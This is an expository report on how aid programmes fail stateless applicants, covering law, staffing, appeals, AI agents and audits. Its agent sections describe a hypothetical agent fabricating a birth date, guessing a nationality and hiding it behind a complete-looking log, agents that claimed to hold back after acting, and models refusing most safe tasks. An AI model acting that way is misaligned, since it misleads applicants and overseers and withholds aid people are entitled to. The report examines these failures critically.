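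Statelessness determination may also be the wrong procedure for Nasra. UNHCR says that people with long-established ties to a country should not go through it there. It recommends either nationality verification, which is a quick process for confirming a nationality the person already has, or a campaign that grants nationality to a whole group. If officials sent Nasra to a statelessness examiner, she might end up with a lesser status than the citizenship she was entitled to.

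When a whole community clearly lacks a nationality, an authority can recognise its members as stateless without fully investigating each one, unless there is evidence against an individual. This saves much work, but officials still have to decide who belongs to the community, and UNHCR says anyone they leave out must be able to challenge the decision.

### Help from paralegals

Nasra is unlikely to assemble this evidence alone. Community paralegals, who know the law on documents but are not lawyers, can explain the forms, find witnesses, go with her to the office and object if a clerk turns her away.

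The World Bank reports that paralegals from Kenya's Nubian minority opened more than 1,200 cases in 18 months, and that hundreds of people obtained documents. It also reports that more than 1,400 Urdu speakers in Bangladesh received documents in one year, a figure from a 2014 blog post by Namati, a legal aid organisation. These counts show that paralegals can handle many cases, but without a comparison group, nobody can tell how many of these people would have succeeded on their own. The Bank also says a paralegal's presence often deters discrimination, which is plausible, but it cites no test of this.

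Experiments on other kinds of legal help give mixed results. In Liberia, Justin Sandefur and Bilal Siddiqi found that people whom paralegals helped with local disputes were more satisfied with how their cases ended and had more secure access to food. In Massachusetts, James Greiner and Cassandra Wolos Pattanayak randomly offered law students' help to people in appeals over unemployment benefits. People offered help won 76 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for the others. Chance could explain the difference, and the offer made cases take longer.

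One possible reason for the Massachusetts result is that the judges there questioned the parties themselves, so claimants had less need of a lawyer. If this is right, an office can reduce the need for paralegals by making its own staff look for evidence. Manby similarly recommends that registration staff help people who lack documents instead of rejecting them, according to Biometric Update's *Build digital ID systems that address underlying causes of statelessness*. But a paralegal is still useful where people are afraid of the office.

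### Having enough reviewers to meet the deadline

A time limit can't be met without enough reviewers. Suppose the programme, now a national one, receives 10,000 applications a day, and 3 per cent of them, or 300, need a person's decision. Fifteen reviewers who each decide 20 cases a day can keep up. Twelve would decide only 240, leaving 60 undecided each day and a backlog of 3,000 after 50 working days.

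At 240 decisions a day, someone who joins the end of that queue waits 12.5 working days. After 250 working days, or about a year, the backlog is 15,000 and the wait is about three months. Hiring three more reviewers at that point would stop the queue growing but would not shorten it.

Even 15 reviewers leave no margin. If a tenth of staff are usually ill or on leave, the programme must employ 17. If a new database raises the share of applications that need review from 3 to 4 per cent, the programme needs 20 reviewers at work each day. Reducing referrals may be cheaper than hiring. If 100 of the 300 daily cases come from spelling differences that better matching would resolve, ten reviewers can handle the rest.

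Some cases also take far longer than the average. A reviewer who handles 20 cases in a seven-hour day has 21 minutes for each, which is enough to compare two spellings of a name but not to trace Nasra's mother. Suppose that three of the 300 daily cases are like hers and need two days' work each. Those three would occupy six reviewers and the other 297 would still need 15, so 1 per cent of the cases would take up more than a quarter of the staff.

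When managers judge reviewers by the number of cases they close, reviewers have a reason to leave difficult cases until last. These cases need a separate queue with its own specialists and deadline. For statelessness claims, UNHCR prefers that local offices take applications and hold interviews while a central team makes the decisions, because the team's officials gain experience.

*AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026), a paper on allocating scarce humanitarian aid, proposes that software may queue people for human review but may not reject anyone on its own. Nowak tested the model on an invented population, so the results are weak evidence of how the rule would work in a real programme. The rule prevents automatic refusals, but a person who waits a year without food is no better off than one the software rejected. It therefore needs a deadline for review and interim help for people who are waiting. Paying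 for interim help also gives the programme a reason to hire more reviewers when there is a backlog.

### Correcting the record and allowing an appeal

If the official approves Nasra's application but leaves her record as it was, the same checks will fail next month. The official should enter the new finding, the evidence and the date, and keep the old entry as history. They should also add a note linking her clinic file to her ration record despite the different spellings. In a second note, they should ask the shop to confirm her identity without a fingerprint, as staff could in Andhra Pradesh.

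Other offices may have copied the old value. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation that corrects someone's data must report the correction to everyone it disclosed the data to, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. It can only do this if it has recorded where the data went.

The World Bank recommends that a refusal by the official trigger a flag in the system, so that a different official can review it. After that, the applicant should be able to go to an independent grievance body and to the courts. UNHCR similarly wants an independent body to hear statelessness appeals on the facts as well as the law, because the first examiner may have misjudged the evidence.

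An automatic second look matters because few people appeal. KFF found that in 2022 patients in Medicare Advantage, the private plans within America's public health insurance for older people, appealed about 10 per cent of refusals to approve treatment in advance. About 83 per cent of those appeals succeeded at least in part. Out of 1,000 refusals, then, patients appealed about 100 and won about 83. The people who appealed probably had better cases than the rest. But if just one in ten of the other 900 refusals was wrong, 90 mistakes would have gone uncorrected, more than the number corrected on appeal.

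### What the law requires

The 1954 convention requires the countries that have joined it to issue identity papers to any stateless person on their territory who has no valid travel document, even if that person is there unlawfully. According to UNHCR, a person is stateless as soon as they meet the definition, and an official decision only confirms it.

Stateless people have a weaker claim to food. The convention gives everyone who is stateless and under a state's jurisdiction equal treatment in rationing, but this applies to general systems for distributing scarce goods. A programme for poor households looks more like public relief, which the convention guarantees only to people "lawfully staying" in the country. UNHCR argues that applicants awaiting a decision should still get help with basic needs under human rights law.

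In the United States, *Goldberg v. Kelly* also set rules for the hearing it requires. The state must tell welfare recipients its reasons in advance and let them speak in person, question witnesses against them and bring a lawyer if they can find one. An impartial official must base the decision on the evidence from the hearing and explain it. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court declined to require such a hearing before the government ends disability benefits. It weighed the person's interest, the risk of a mistake and how far more procedure would reduce it, and the cost to the government. The Court thought disability decisions depended mostly on written medical reports. By that reasoning, someone like Nasra, whose case depends on whether an official believes her neighbours, has a stronger claim to a hearing, although neither ruling dealt with first-time applicants.

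Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to decisions made solely by machine that have legal or similarly serious effects. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by national or EU law. Under the contract and consent exceptions, a person can still demand human intervention, state her view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated benefit decisions must provide suitable safeguards, but Article 22 does not specify them. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can count as an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. An office therefore might not escape the rule by adding a clerk who nearly always accepts the software's answer.

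The EU's AI Act classifies AI systems that evaluate eligibility for essential public benefits as high-risk, which brings duties such as human oversight. The European Commission's examples include software that only recommends a decision to a caseworker, and software that flags applications for possible fraud, because a flag can delay or stop a payment. Software that only assigns cases to officials is not high-risk. Adding a human reviewer does not change the classification, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's summary of the Commission's draft guidelines. The Act does not count software that only follows rules written by people as AI, so a rule such as "hold the file if nationality is blank" probably falls outside it.

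These duties do not apply yet. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the start date for benefit systems to 2 December 2027 (the text is on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database). Systems already in use by then are covered only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if unchanged. A benefits agency that installed a system in 2026 could therefore run it unchanged for about four years before the duties applied. An aid charity may never have to comply, because the benefits rule covers only public authorities and those acting for them, as Nowak points out.

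The Act also contains a right to an explanation, set out on the *Article 86* page of the European Commission's online guide. Someone harmed by a decision that relied on a high-risk system can ask what part the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The Omnibus postponed the rules that define which systems are high-risk, though not this article, so an office could argue that nobody can use the right before December 2027.

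### Bias, bribery and deference to the machine

All of this relies on officials, and officials are often the reason a person has no papers. The World Bank describes clerks with unchecked discretion, minorities who face extra hurdles and applicants who pay bribes to get documents. Automation appeals to many reformers because it removes the official who could demand a bribe.

Human decisions can depend heavily on who makes them. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag compared how American immigration judges decided asylum claims. In Miami, a Colombian applicant had a 5 per cent chance of success before one judge and an 88 per cent chance before another in the same building. Differences between individual cases are very unlikely to explain a gap that large.

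Bribery can also defeat the purpose of a check. In an experiment in Delhi, Marianne Bertrand and colleagues offered some applicants for a driving licence a bonus for getting it quickly. These applicants were more likely than others to get a licence, but also more likely to pay extra through private agents and to get a licence without being able to drive. A similar market could develop for witness statements.

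Officials may also approve whatever the software suggests. From 2014, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could get. Staff could change the result, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish rights group, found that they did so in only 0.58 per cent of cases. The reasons included lack of time and fear of supervisors. The low rate could mean that the software was usually right, but staff had little chance to check.

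Michigan's unemployment agency used software to accuse claimants of fraud between 2013 and 2015, and its later review allows a rare comparison of accusations made with and without human involvement. Of the 40,195 accusations made by software alone, 85 per cent were wrong, compared with 44 per cent of the 22,589 in which a person had some part. The two groups may have contained different kinds of cases, so human involvement may not account for the whole difference. Even with a person involved, almost 10,000 accusations were wrong.

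Other research is more favourable to human reviewers. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with 1,345 civil servants, and found no sign that people followed an algorithm's advice more readily than a human expert's. In one experiment, however, members of the public were more likely to follow advice that matched an ethnic stereotype, whichever source it came from. In Pennsylvania, Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues studied staff who screened calls about child neglect. A software fault had produced some wrong risk scores. The staff, who had other information about the family and could use it, were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong.

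That suggests giving reviewers facts the software did not have, and time to use them. Article 14 of the AI Act (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya) requires providers to design systems so that overseers can stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on a machine. Awareness is weak protection for a reviewer with 21 minutes per case. It would probably help more if reviewers wrote down their own view before seeing the software's recommendation, and if nobody lost a bonus for disagreeing with it.

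To limit bribery, the programme can assign cases at random, so that applicants and agents cannot choose a friendly official, and have one person interview witnesses and another decide. Random assignment also makes bias easier to find. If two officials receive similar cases and one approves 5 per cent while the other approves 88, a supervisor should look at both officials' decisions. The second review should cover a sample of approvals as well as the refusals, because an applicant who paid for an approval will not appeal against it.

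A published list of sufficient evidence would limit discretion further. The programme might decide, for example, that a clinic record and one witness to the birth always prove that someone was born in the district, so that no clerk can demand more or charge for accepting them. But if officials could accept only listed evidence, people with other evidence would become misfit cases again. Officials should have to accept what is on the list and be free to accept other evidence if they give written reasons.

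## Training an AI agent to handle people its rules do not cover

A programme short of reviewers may give part of their work to an AI agent, a language model that can take actions such as searching a database or filing a form. This could be much better for Nasra than a web form. An agent can question her in her own language, and she can explain that her mother's family lives on both sides of the border, which no drop-down menu would let her do. But an agent can also fill in a missing birth date with a plausible guess without anyone noticing.

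### How an agent handles an application

The developers give the model a set of tools and a written policy that sets out who qualifies and what evidence counts. A tool is a small program that the model can call, for example to search the civil register. The applicant and the model exchange messages. To get information or to act, the model writes a tool call, which names the tool and gives the values it needs. Ordinary software runs the call and returns the result, and the model continues from there. The last call usually grants the application, refuses it or passes it to a person.

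Developers often test such agents on tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. *Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) lists 14 tools for the airline agent, including one to cancel a reservation and one to transfer the customer to a human. According to *PolicyGuide* (2026), the agent must refuse the request in some tasks and change the database in others. It succeeds only if both the final database and what it told the customer are right.

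Each tool has a list of fields, some of them compulsory. If the food programme's tool for submitting an application requires a full birth date and a country of nationality, a call without them returns an error and the agent has to try again. Like the clerk who could not save the form, the agent cannot submit the application until both fields are filled in.

### Where agents are in use

Governments have mostly started with simpler work. In September 2025 Ukraine launched Diia.AI, an assistant on its public services portal that can issue income certificates through a chat. Users have to log in, so people without a record cannot use it. The British government announced in January 2026 that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, would help it build and test an assistant for its GOV.UK website, starting with support for jobseekers. The bank Goldman Sachs said in February 2026 that it was developing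 agents with Anthropic for tasks that include vetting new clients. There is little public evidence about agents that decide benefit claims on their own.

Findings about older government software may not apply to agents. The software that wrongly accused people of fraud in Michigan, for instance, could not hold a conversation, so nobody could persuade it to act differently, as they might persuade an agent. In *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) sort government AI into five types, ranging from hand-coded rules to agents. Of the recent research papers they checked, 41 per cent drew broader conclusions than the system studied could support.

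### A poor handling of Nasra's case

Nasra applies on a tablet at the ration shop, and the agent asks for her birth certificate. She says she has none, so the agent tells her to get a copy from the civil registry, which has no record of her birth. When she returns, the agent starts a new session with no memory of the first and asks for the certificate again.

On her third visit she gives her approximate age. The tool requires a full date, so the agent enters 1 January. Language models invent dates like this. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three wrong dates in three attempts, including 1 January.

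The tool also requires a country. Nasra has mentioned an aunt across the border, so the agent chooses that country as the closest fit. Because she is now listed as a foreigner, the next search looks for a residence permit and finds none, and the agent tells her that she "does not meet the requirements". It does not explain why, so she never learns that it guessed her nationality. Anyone who reads the log will see a complete form and a finished task.

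The applicant might have got the food by insisting that an official had already approved him. The agent might then have entered "lawful resident" without checking. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) traces this risk to training. People who rate a model's answers tend to prefer confident, agreeable ones, and a model that has learned to please them in conversation may do the same when it uses tools. The applicant may well be entitled to the food, but the false entry could be treated as fraud in a later check. An agent that yields to pressure also puts people who are afraid to argue at a disadvantage.

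### A better handling

A better agent asks for the certificate once and accepts "I have none." It then asks about things Nasra knows, such as who was present at her birth. It searches the clinic's files, allowing for different spellings and birth years, and finds her file. It records an estimated year of birth, sets her nationality to "not yet checked" and reads the entries back to her.

The agent approves one month's food while someone checks the case, as the policy allows. It sends an official a note listing what is missing, which registers it has searched and which neighbours could testify. It tells Nasra who will decide and by when, and that her food will continue until then.

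Most of this depends on how the programme sets up the agent. Even a very capable model cannot record "not yet checked" if the tool accepts only country names, or refer the case to someone without a tool for doing so.

### Tools, policies and training examples

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian propose a checkpoint between the model and its tools. Before a tool call runs, separate software checks that the required fields are filled in, that the agent has confirmed the facts it is relying on, and that someone has authorised the action. If a check fails, the agent asks for the missing item, makes one limited attempt to verify the facts, or hands the case to a person with an account of what it tried.

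They tested this on seven models in 144 simulated scenarios from personnel management and computer administration. The agent should have stopped in 120 of these and had everything it needed in the other 24. The simpler remedy, written instructions to be careful, had very uneven effects. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, stopped in 83 per cent of the hazardous cases with these instructions, up from 53 per cent, but completed only one of the 24 safe tasks, down from 19. Two Claude models also refused nearly all the safe tasks, while three other models completed more of them than before. With the checkpoint, all seven models stopped in 87 to 91 per cent of the hazardous cases and completed 75 to 92 per cent of the safe ones.

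These results come from a small test with only 24 safe tasks, but they support enforcing important rules in software instead of relying on the prompt. But for people who fit none of the categories, the fields need to change first. A checkpoint that blocks every application with no nationality would also block Nasra's, and asking her again would not help. The tool must accept "not yet checked" as a nationality entry and a year alone as a birth date. The escalation tool should record the missing fact and start any interim help that the rules allow.

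The policy should also state the purpose of each requirement. An agent told only that "Applicants must provide a birth certificate" has no way to proceed when an applicant doesn't have one. It could look for a clinic record instead if the policy read, "We ask for a birth certificate to confirm the applicant's age and parents; see the list of other evidence."

Models also need training examples of cases that fit no category. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested one family of models after each stage of training. Training on example answers made the models worse at recognising questions that lacked necessary information. The researchers suggest that the examples included too few such questions.

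Adding "I don't know" to training examples at random is a poor way to teach a model when to decline to answer. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) replaced the correct answer with "I don't know" in a random 30 per cent of a small model's training examples, then trained it further with rewards. The resulting model declined to answer more often than one trained with the same rewards alone, but it got fewer questions right (39 per cent instead of 46), and the share of wrong answers fell only from 46 to 40 per cent.

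Pairs of similar cases could better teach an agent when missing information matters. In one file, Nasra has no known nationality but holds a residence permit, so she qualifies for food and the agent should grant it. In a second file, identical except that the permit is missing, the agent should escalate. Without examples like the first, the agent may learn to escalate whenever a field is blank, even if the blank doesn't affect the decision.

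### Rewards that favour guessing

Developers also train models by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks, a scoring rule rates each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If a correct answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, a guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while admitting ignorance earns 0. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave only partial credit.

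The usual remedy is to take points away for wrong answers. Suppose an agent earns 1 point for a right decision, loses 2 for a wrong one and gets 0 for escalating. If its chance of being right is *p*, acting earns on average

*p* − 2(1 − *p*) = 3*p* − 2

This is positive only when *p* is more than two-thirds. In general, a penalty of *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) makes acting worthwhile only when confidence is above *t*, so a 90 per cent threshold needs a penalty of 9. *TIAR* (2026) points out that with a penalty of 1, the threshold is always one half, however difficult the cases are.

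The penalty can also differ between the two kinds of mistake. If a wrong refusal does five times as much harm as a wrong grant, as in the earlier food example, a designer could deduct 5 points for a wrong refusal and 1 for a wrong grant. The agent would then refuse only if the chance that the applicant is entitled were below one in six, grant only if it were above one in two, and escalate in between.

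The score also depends on who decides which answers count as correct. If the training files come from clerks who recorded stateless people under a neighbouring country, the agent will earn a point for making the same guess.

### When escalation pays too well

A small bonus for escalating would make the agent less hesitant to ask for help, but it would also make acting the better choice in fewer cases. With a bonus of *b*, acting has a higher expected reward than escalating only when 3*p* − 2 is more than *b*, or when *p* is above (2 + *b*) ÷ 3.

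Take the national programme from the previous section, with 10,000 applications a day and reviewers who each decide 20 cases. Imagine that the agent has a 97 per cent chance of being right in 8,000 of these applications, 80 per cent in 1,700 and 40 per cent in 300. An agent that maximised its score would behave like this:

| Bonus for escalating | Acting pays if *p* is above | Cases escalated each day | Reviewers needed |
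|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 300 | 15 |
| 0.5 | 83% | 2,000 | 100 |
| 1 | Never pays | 10,000 | 500 |

If the programme has only 15 reviewers, a bonus of 0.5 puts Nasra in a queue with 1,700 people whose cases the agent would probably have decided correctly.

Jha and colleagues observed this effect in real models. They trained two small ones on multiple-choice questions from medical exams, with 1 point for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and varied the reward for "I don't know":

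| Reward for "I don't know" | Answering pays if *p* is above | Smaller model says "I don't know" | Larger model says "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 7% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 78% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 100% | 41% |

With four options, a random guess is right a quarter of the time, so in the first row guessing never does worse than not answering. Between the first row and the last, the larger model's wrong answers fell from 39 to 10 per cent, but its right answers also fell, from 61 to 48 per cent. The smaller model answered no questions in the last row. The tests used only about 100 questions, though differences this large are unlikely to be chance.

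*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) explains how training can also make a model abstain too often without any bonus for abstaining. If answering every question loses points on average, training makes the model less inclined to answer any question, including those it would get right, because much the same internal signal governs them all. Once it rarely answers, it earns too few points from right answers to reverse the trend. Developers usually add a term that pulls the model back towards its original behaviour, but this pull also weakens as the model answers less often.

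Jha and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Before training, the smaller model got 47 per cent of the questions right, below the 50 per cent at which answering breaks even when "I don't know" earns nothing. The larger model got 67.5 per cent right, above the threshold in every row. *KARL* (2026) describes a similar "abstention trap" early in training, when a model's attempts at hard questions contain only wrong answers and abstentions, so abstaining always scores best.

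Che and colleagues recommend leaving the decision to abstain out of training. The model always gives an answer and a confidence *c* between 0 and 1. It receives a reward for being correct, plus a score of 1 − (*Y* − *c*)², where *Y* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. When the true chance of being right is 60 per cent, reporting 0.6 scores 0.76 on average and reporting 0.9 scores 0.67, so the model scores highest by reporting its confidence accurately. The programme sets the threshold for escalation afterwards, and can use different thresholds for food and for voting without retraining the model. In their experiments this method improved coverage, accuracy and the reliability of the confidence reports together, but the models were much smaller than those in commercial agents. The method also does not ensure that the reports are accurate for a small group such as stateless applicants.

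Training can also reward an agent for useful requests for help and penalise it for useless ones. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, gave a model 0.3 points for each question that addressed a real gap in its instructions and took away 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. They also rewarded the model according to the share of gaps it found. After training, the model asked better questions and completed more tasks, and some of the improvement carried over between database work and programming. A food programme would need a larger penalty for repeated questions, since a needless request for a birth certificate can force Nasra to travel for a day.

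### What tests of current models cover

No published study appears to have tested an AI agent on stateless or undocumented applicants. The nearest evidence comes from tests that use unanswerable questions or office tasks in which something is missing.

*AbstentionBench* collected more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. A typical one asks how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight. Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models and found that larger ones were hardly better at abstaining. Two models given extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24 per cent less on average than the models they were built from, and often made up the missing facts. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models show internal signs of recognising that a problem has no solution, yet fail to say so. The models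 in *AbstentionBench* are now well out of date, so its scores are mainly of historical interest.

Later tests showed the same weakness in agents. Trinh and colleagues removed essential information from 300 programming and database tasks and let the agents ask for it. With full information, the agents completed 75 to 89 per cent of the tasks within three attempts. Left to decide when to ask, they completed 4 to 24 per cent.

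*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) is the broadest test of whether agents stop when they should. It contains 263 pairs of tasks that differ in one detail, so that the agent should act in one and hold back in the other. An agent that always acts or always refuses gets no pairs right. The best of 17 models, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5 per cent of the pairs right. On average, the models correctly handled 81 per cent of the tasks where they should have acted, but only 59 per cent of those where they should have held back. Developers have since released stronger models, which may do better.

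Two of the paper's categories resemble Nasra's problems. When the request lacked a required value, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest score, with 69 per cent of the pairs right. When two sources disagreed, as her clinic file and ration record do, no model got more than 40 per cent right. In tasks where the problem appeared only during the work, 74 per cent of the failures happened after a tool had returned the warning sign. In 2.6 per cent of the runs where the agent should have held back, it took the action and then told the user it had held back.

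*CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also tests whether customer-service agents follow rules, using seven models and 120 simulated tasks from six regulated fields, including government benefits. In the benefits tasks, the agents reached the right outcome in 118 of 140 runs, but they followed every required step, such as giving the customer a notice, in only six of those 118. For Nasra, a missing notice could keep her from learning of her right to appeal. A language model judged many of the steps. In a sample used to develop that judge, an expert agreed with 95 per cent of the failures it found, so most of the failures are probably real.

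An agent can also score well on a benchmark by doing nothing. In many tau2-bench tasks, the right response is to refuse, according to *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026). Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian note that an agent that returned only empty responses scored 38 per cent on the original tau-bench, more than GPT-4o.

Even a high score on these tests would reveal little about how an agent would treat Nasra. In HiL-Bench, every gap has a single correct answer that the agent can get by asking. *CXBench* excludes any task that requires the simulated customer to confirm a fact missing from their file, so it leaves out someone who does not know her nationality. *AgentAbstain* counts both a refusal and a request for more information as success, so an agent could pass by refusing Nasra outright or by sending her away for a certificate that does not exist.

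### How far an agent should interpret a rule

If a policy states its purpose, the agent may act on that purpose when the wording does not fit. Legal philosophers have argued for decades about how far officials should do this. In 1958 H. L. A. Hart argued that a rule banning vehicles from a park has clear cases, such as cars, and doubtful ones, such as roller skates, that someone has to decide. Lon Fuller replied that even the clear cases depend on the rule's purpose, since a working army truck mounted as a war memorial is plainly a vehicle, but keeping it out is hardly what the rule was meant to do.

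Software that applies rules literally can do harm that its developers never intended. Rystrøm and colleagues give the example of a rule that refuses a benefit to anyone unemployed for more than six months, which may exclude women on maternity leave. A sensible official would notice the problem, and an agent that knew the rule's purpose might too.

Applicants need to predict how their cases will be decided. A language model may respond differently to two people with the same facts because one explained her case better. If it interprets a rule the same way every time, its interpretation becomes a new rule for millions of people, although no legislature or minister adopted it. In many legal systems, officials cannot delegate their discretion without legal authority. It may also be unclear whether the official, the agency or the company that supplied the model should be held responsible for a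 mistake.

These objections are much weaker when the agent uses a rule's purpose only to decide how to help. It can work out that a clinic record might prove Nasra's age, search for one and suggest it to the official, because none of this settles her claim. It can also choose among options that the policy already allows, such as a month's provisional food. It should not use the purpose to refuse someone who meets the written conditions, or to grant a benefit that the law expressly denies, such as a national ID card for the foreign engineer. If the wording and the purpose conflict, the agent should set out both readings and let an official decide.

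Sending every such conflict to an official takes time. If officials keep settling the same question the same way, the programme should add their answer to the written policy. The agent can then apply it without interpreting anything, and applicants can read it before they come.

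## Auditing a system for the people it misses

If an AI agent guesses Nasra's nationality, an auditor can find the guess in its log. But no log records a neighbour who went home when the clerk asked for a birth certificate, so an audit of the food programme has to look beyond the programme's own records.

### The missing denominator

Suppose the logs show 10,000 applications from entitled people, of which the programme granted 9,700, or 97 per cent. If another 2,000 entitled people never applied, or left before a clerk opened a file, the programme serves only 9,700 out of 12,000, or about 81 per cent. The logs alone can't be used to calculate this second figure because they don't record the total number of entitled people. The logged figure can even improve while the service gets worse, because refusals fall if clerks tell people without papers not to bother applying.

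Other sources can help to find these people, though each misses some of them:

| Source | Whom it can find | Whom it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Household survey | People who never applied or gave up | People with no fixed home, people afraid to answer, very small groups |
| Outreach records, such as paralegals' files | People whom a clerk turned away without a written refusal | People in places that no paralegal visits |
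| Complaints and appeals | People who know about a decision and dare to object | People who blame themselves or fear officials |

In Jharkhand, it took a household survey to show that most of the cancelled ration cards belonged to real families. But a survey can miss the same people the register does. Interviewers who pick households from a voter roll will miss everyone not on it, so they should begin by listing every dwelling in a random set of villages.

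The comparison group also matters. The 2019 survey of Kenya's Shona covered people living in urban counties, so it is fairer to compare their poverty rate of 53 per cent with the urban average, which the World Bank gives as 29 per cent, than with the national average.

Complaints can reveal a problem quickly if people can see what happened to them. In the first eight months of 2024, the agency that runs the US federal health insurance marketplace received about 275,000 complaints that people had been enrolled in a plan, or had their plan changed, without their consent, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Patient Protection and Affordable Care Act* (2025). But someone whom a clerk turns away at the door has no letter or bill to complain about.

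Appeal files give more detail. California publishes its decisions on food aid appeals, including the agency's reasons, the claimant's objections and the result. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) uses these decisions to test software that checks the agency's explanations against the law. Auditors should also reopen a random sample of refusals that nobody appealed. In US food assistance, they could start with refusals for missed interviews and application errors, since many people refused on these grounds are eligible, according to *Due Process on Hold* (2026).

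Two incomplete lists can give a rough estimate of how many people are on neither. Suppose a survey of a border district finds 200 people whom the programme turned away, paralegals know of 150, and 30 people are on both lists. The survey found a fifth of the people the paralegals know of. If it also found a fifth of everyone else the programme turned away, the total is 1,000, and 680 are on neither list. This assumes that being on one list makes a person no more likely to be on the other. Someone who hides from strangers will probably avoid both, which makes the estimate too low. If auditors fail to match two spellings of one person's name, the estimate will be too high.

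### When every office follows its rules

An audit of a single office can also miss people whose records from one office fail at another. For *Data Patching* (2026), Rahman, Ahmed and Sultana interviewed 41 people in Bangladesh who had had trouble using one institution's record at another, and found three ways a valid record loses its value.

Sometimes the institutions have no working connection. A recruitment board flagged one man because his name was "Mohammad" on his ID card and "Md.", a common short form, on his degree certificate. Neither issuing office had made a mistake, but he had to get a letter from his university to show that both records were his.

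In other cases a connection exists, but the receiving office trusts some people or places less than others. A land office told a woman with valid inheritance papers to bring a male relative. An insurer distrusted a death certificate because it came from outside Dhaka, the capital, and the widow spent more than two years proving her husband's death.

A connection can also stop working after a change of government, technology or rules. One woman had received an old-age allowance for years, until the payments moved to mobile banking. The online system had no record of her, and the details on her ID card and SIM card did not match, so her allowance stopped for months.

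A successful application can hide these problems. Fourteen participants described paying a gatekeeper or go-between. One paid about 20 dollars, and the passport office soon confirmed a document it had been delaying. An auditor who saw only the issued passport would conclude the process had worked.

Rahman and colleagues propose that auditors start with people in a particular area and follow their records from office to office. For each handover, the auditors would compare what the issuing office recorded, what the receiving office recorded and what the person went through. Offices would have to document why they did not accept a record, and to log any long delays or repeated requests for evidence.

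The proposal also gives one authority the power to repair failed handovers. One family needed this after its area moved from a rural council to a municipality. The municipality accepted the family's old tax receipts as genuine but had no matching file, and the council no longer had the authority to update its own file. New systems would have to keep a way to process old records. A public register would list each repair, and auditors would check whether the repair had reduced people's visits, delays and costs.

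Nobody has tried this audit yet. The researchers recruited people who had already had difficulties and did not check these people's accounts with officials, so the interviews show how records fail but not how often. The method would still suit Nasra's case, because the clinic has a valid file on her, the ration office finds no match, and only she can say how many times she has travelled between them.

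### Building a test with invented applicants

Auditors can also test a system with invented applicants, as GAO did with the US health insurance marketplace. In late 2024, four fictitious applicants used Social Security numbers that the government had never issued, and all four got subsidised cover. The marketplace told one of them that it had confirmed the applicant's income from documents, although GAO had sent none. For 2025, GAO created 20 applicants, including the original four. The marketplace at first approved 19 of them, and 18 still had cover in September.

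GAO warns that these results do not show how common fraud is among real enrollees. GAO tested only for inclusion errors, so auditors should also send applicants who are entitled but lack the usual evidence.

A test for the food programme would start with a list of cases that fit none of its categories. People in those situations would help write the list, because officials may not know which cases exist. The World Bank recommends consulting stateless people directly if this does not put them at risk. Tucker suggests a case that designers could easily overlook. When a community gains citizenship after years of exclusion, a model trained on the old data may go on excluding its members.

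The auditors then invent applicants to test the system. *Hybrid AI for Explainable and Accurate Conversational Agents in eGovernment* (2026) describes a government chatbot whose developers could not test it on real conversations for legal and privacy reasons, so they wrote synthetic cases and asked caseworkers to check them. A language model can write such cases faster, but it may add its own stereotypes. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) recommends using a model from a different family as the judge, in case a model favours its own work.

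Before they run the test, the auditors should decide the right outcome for each applicant from the law and the written policy. Past decisions are a weak guide. *Street-Level AI* (2025) found that language models were poor at predicting which homeless households caseworkers would put first, but that does not show whether the models or the caseworkers were right.

The next step is to vary one fact at a time. For example, a poor woman who lives in the district qualifies if she has a residence permit, a birth certificate and a nationality entry of "not yet checked".

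| The only change | Right outcome |
|---|---|
| The clinic spells her name differently | Grant |
| She has a clinic record but no birth certificate | Grant, if the policy accepts the clinic record |
| She has no residence permit | Give a month's food and escalate |
| She lives in another district | Refuse |

If the system refuses her after the spelling changes, the spelling caused the refusal, unless results vary randomly between runs. But some failures appear only when two problems occur together, as they do for Nasra. Twelve facts that can each be normal or unusual produce 4,096 combinations, but testing the base file, each single change and each pair of changes takes only 1 + 12 + 66 = 79 files.

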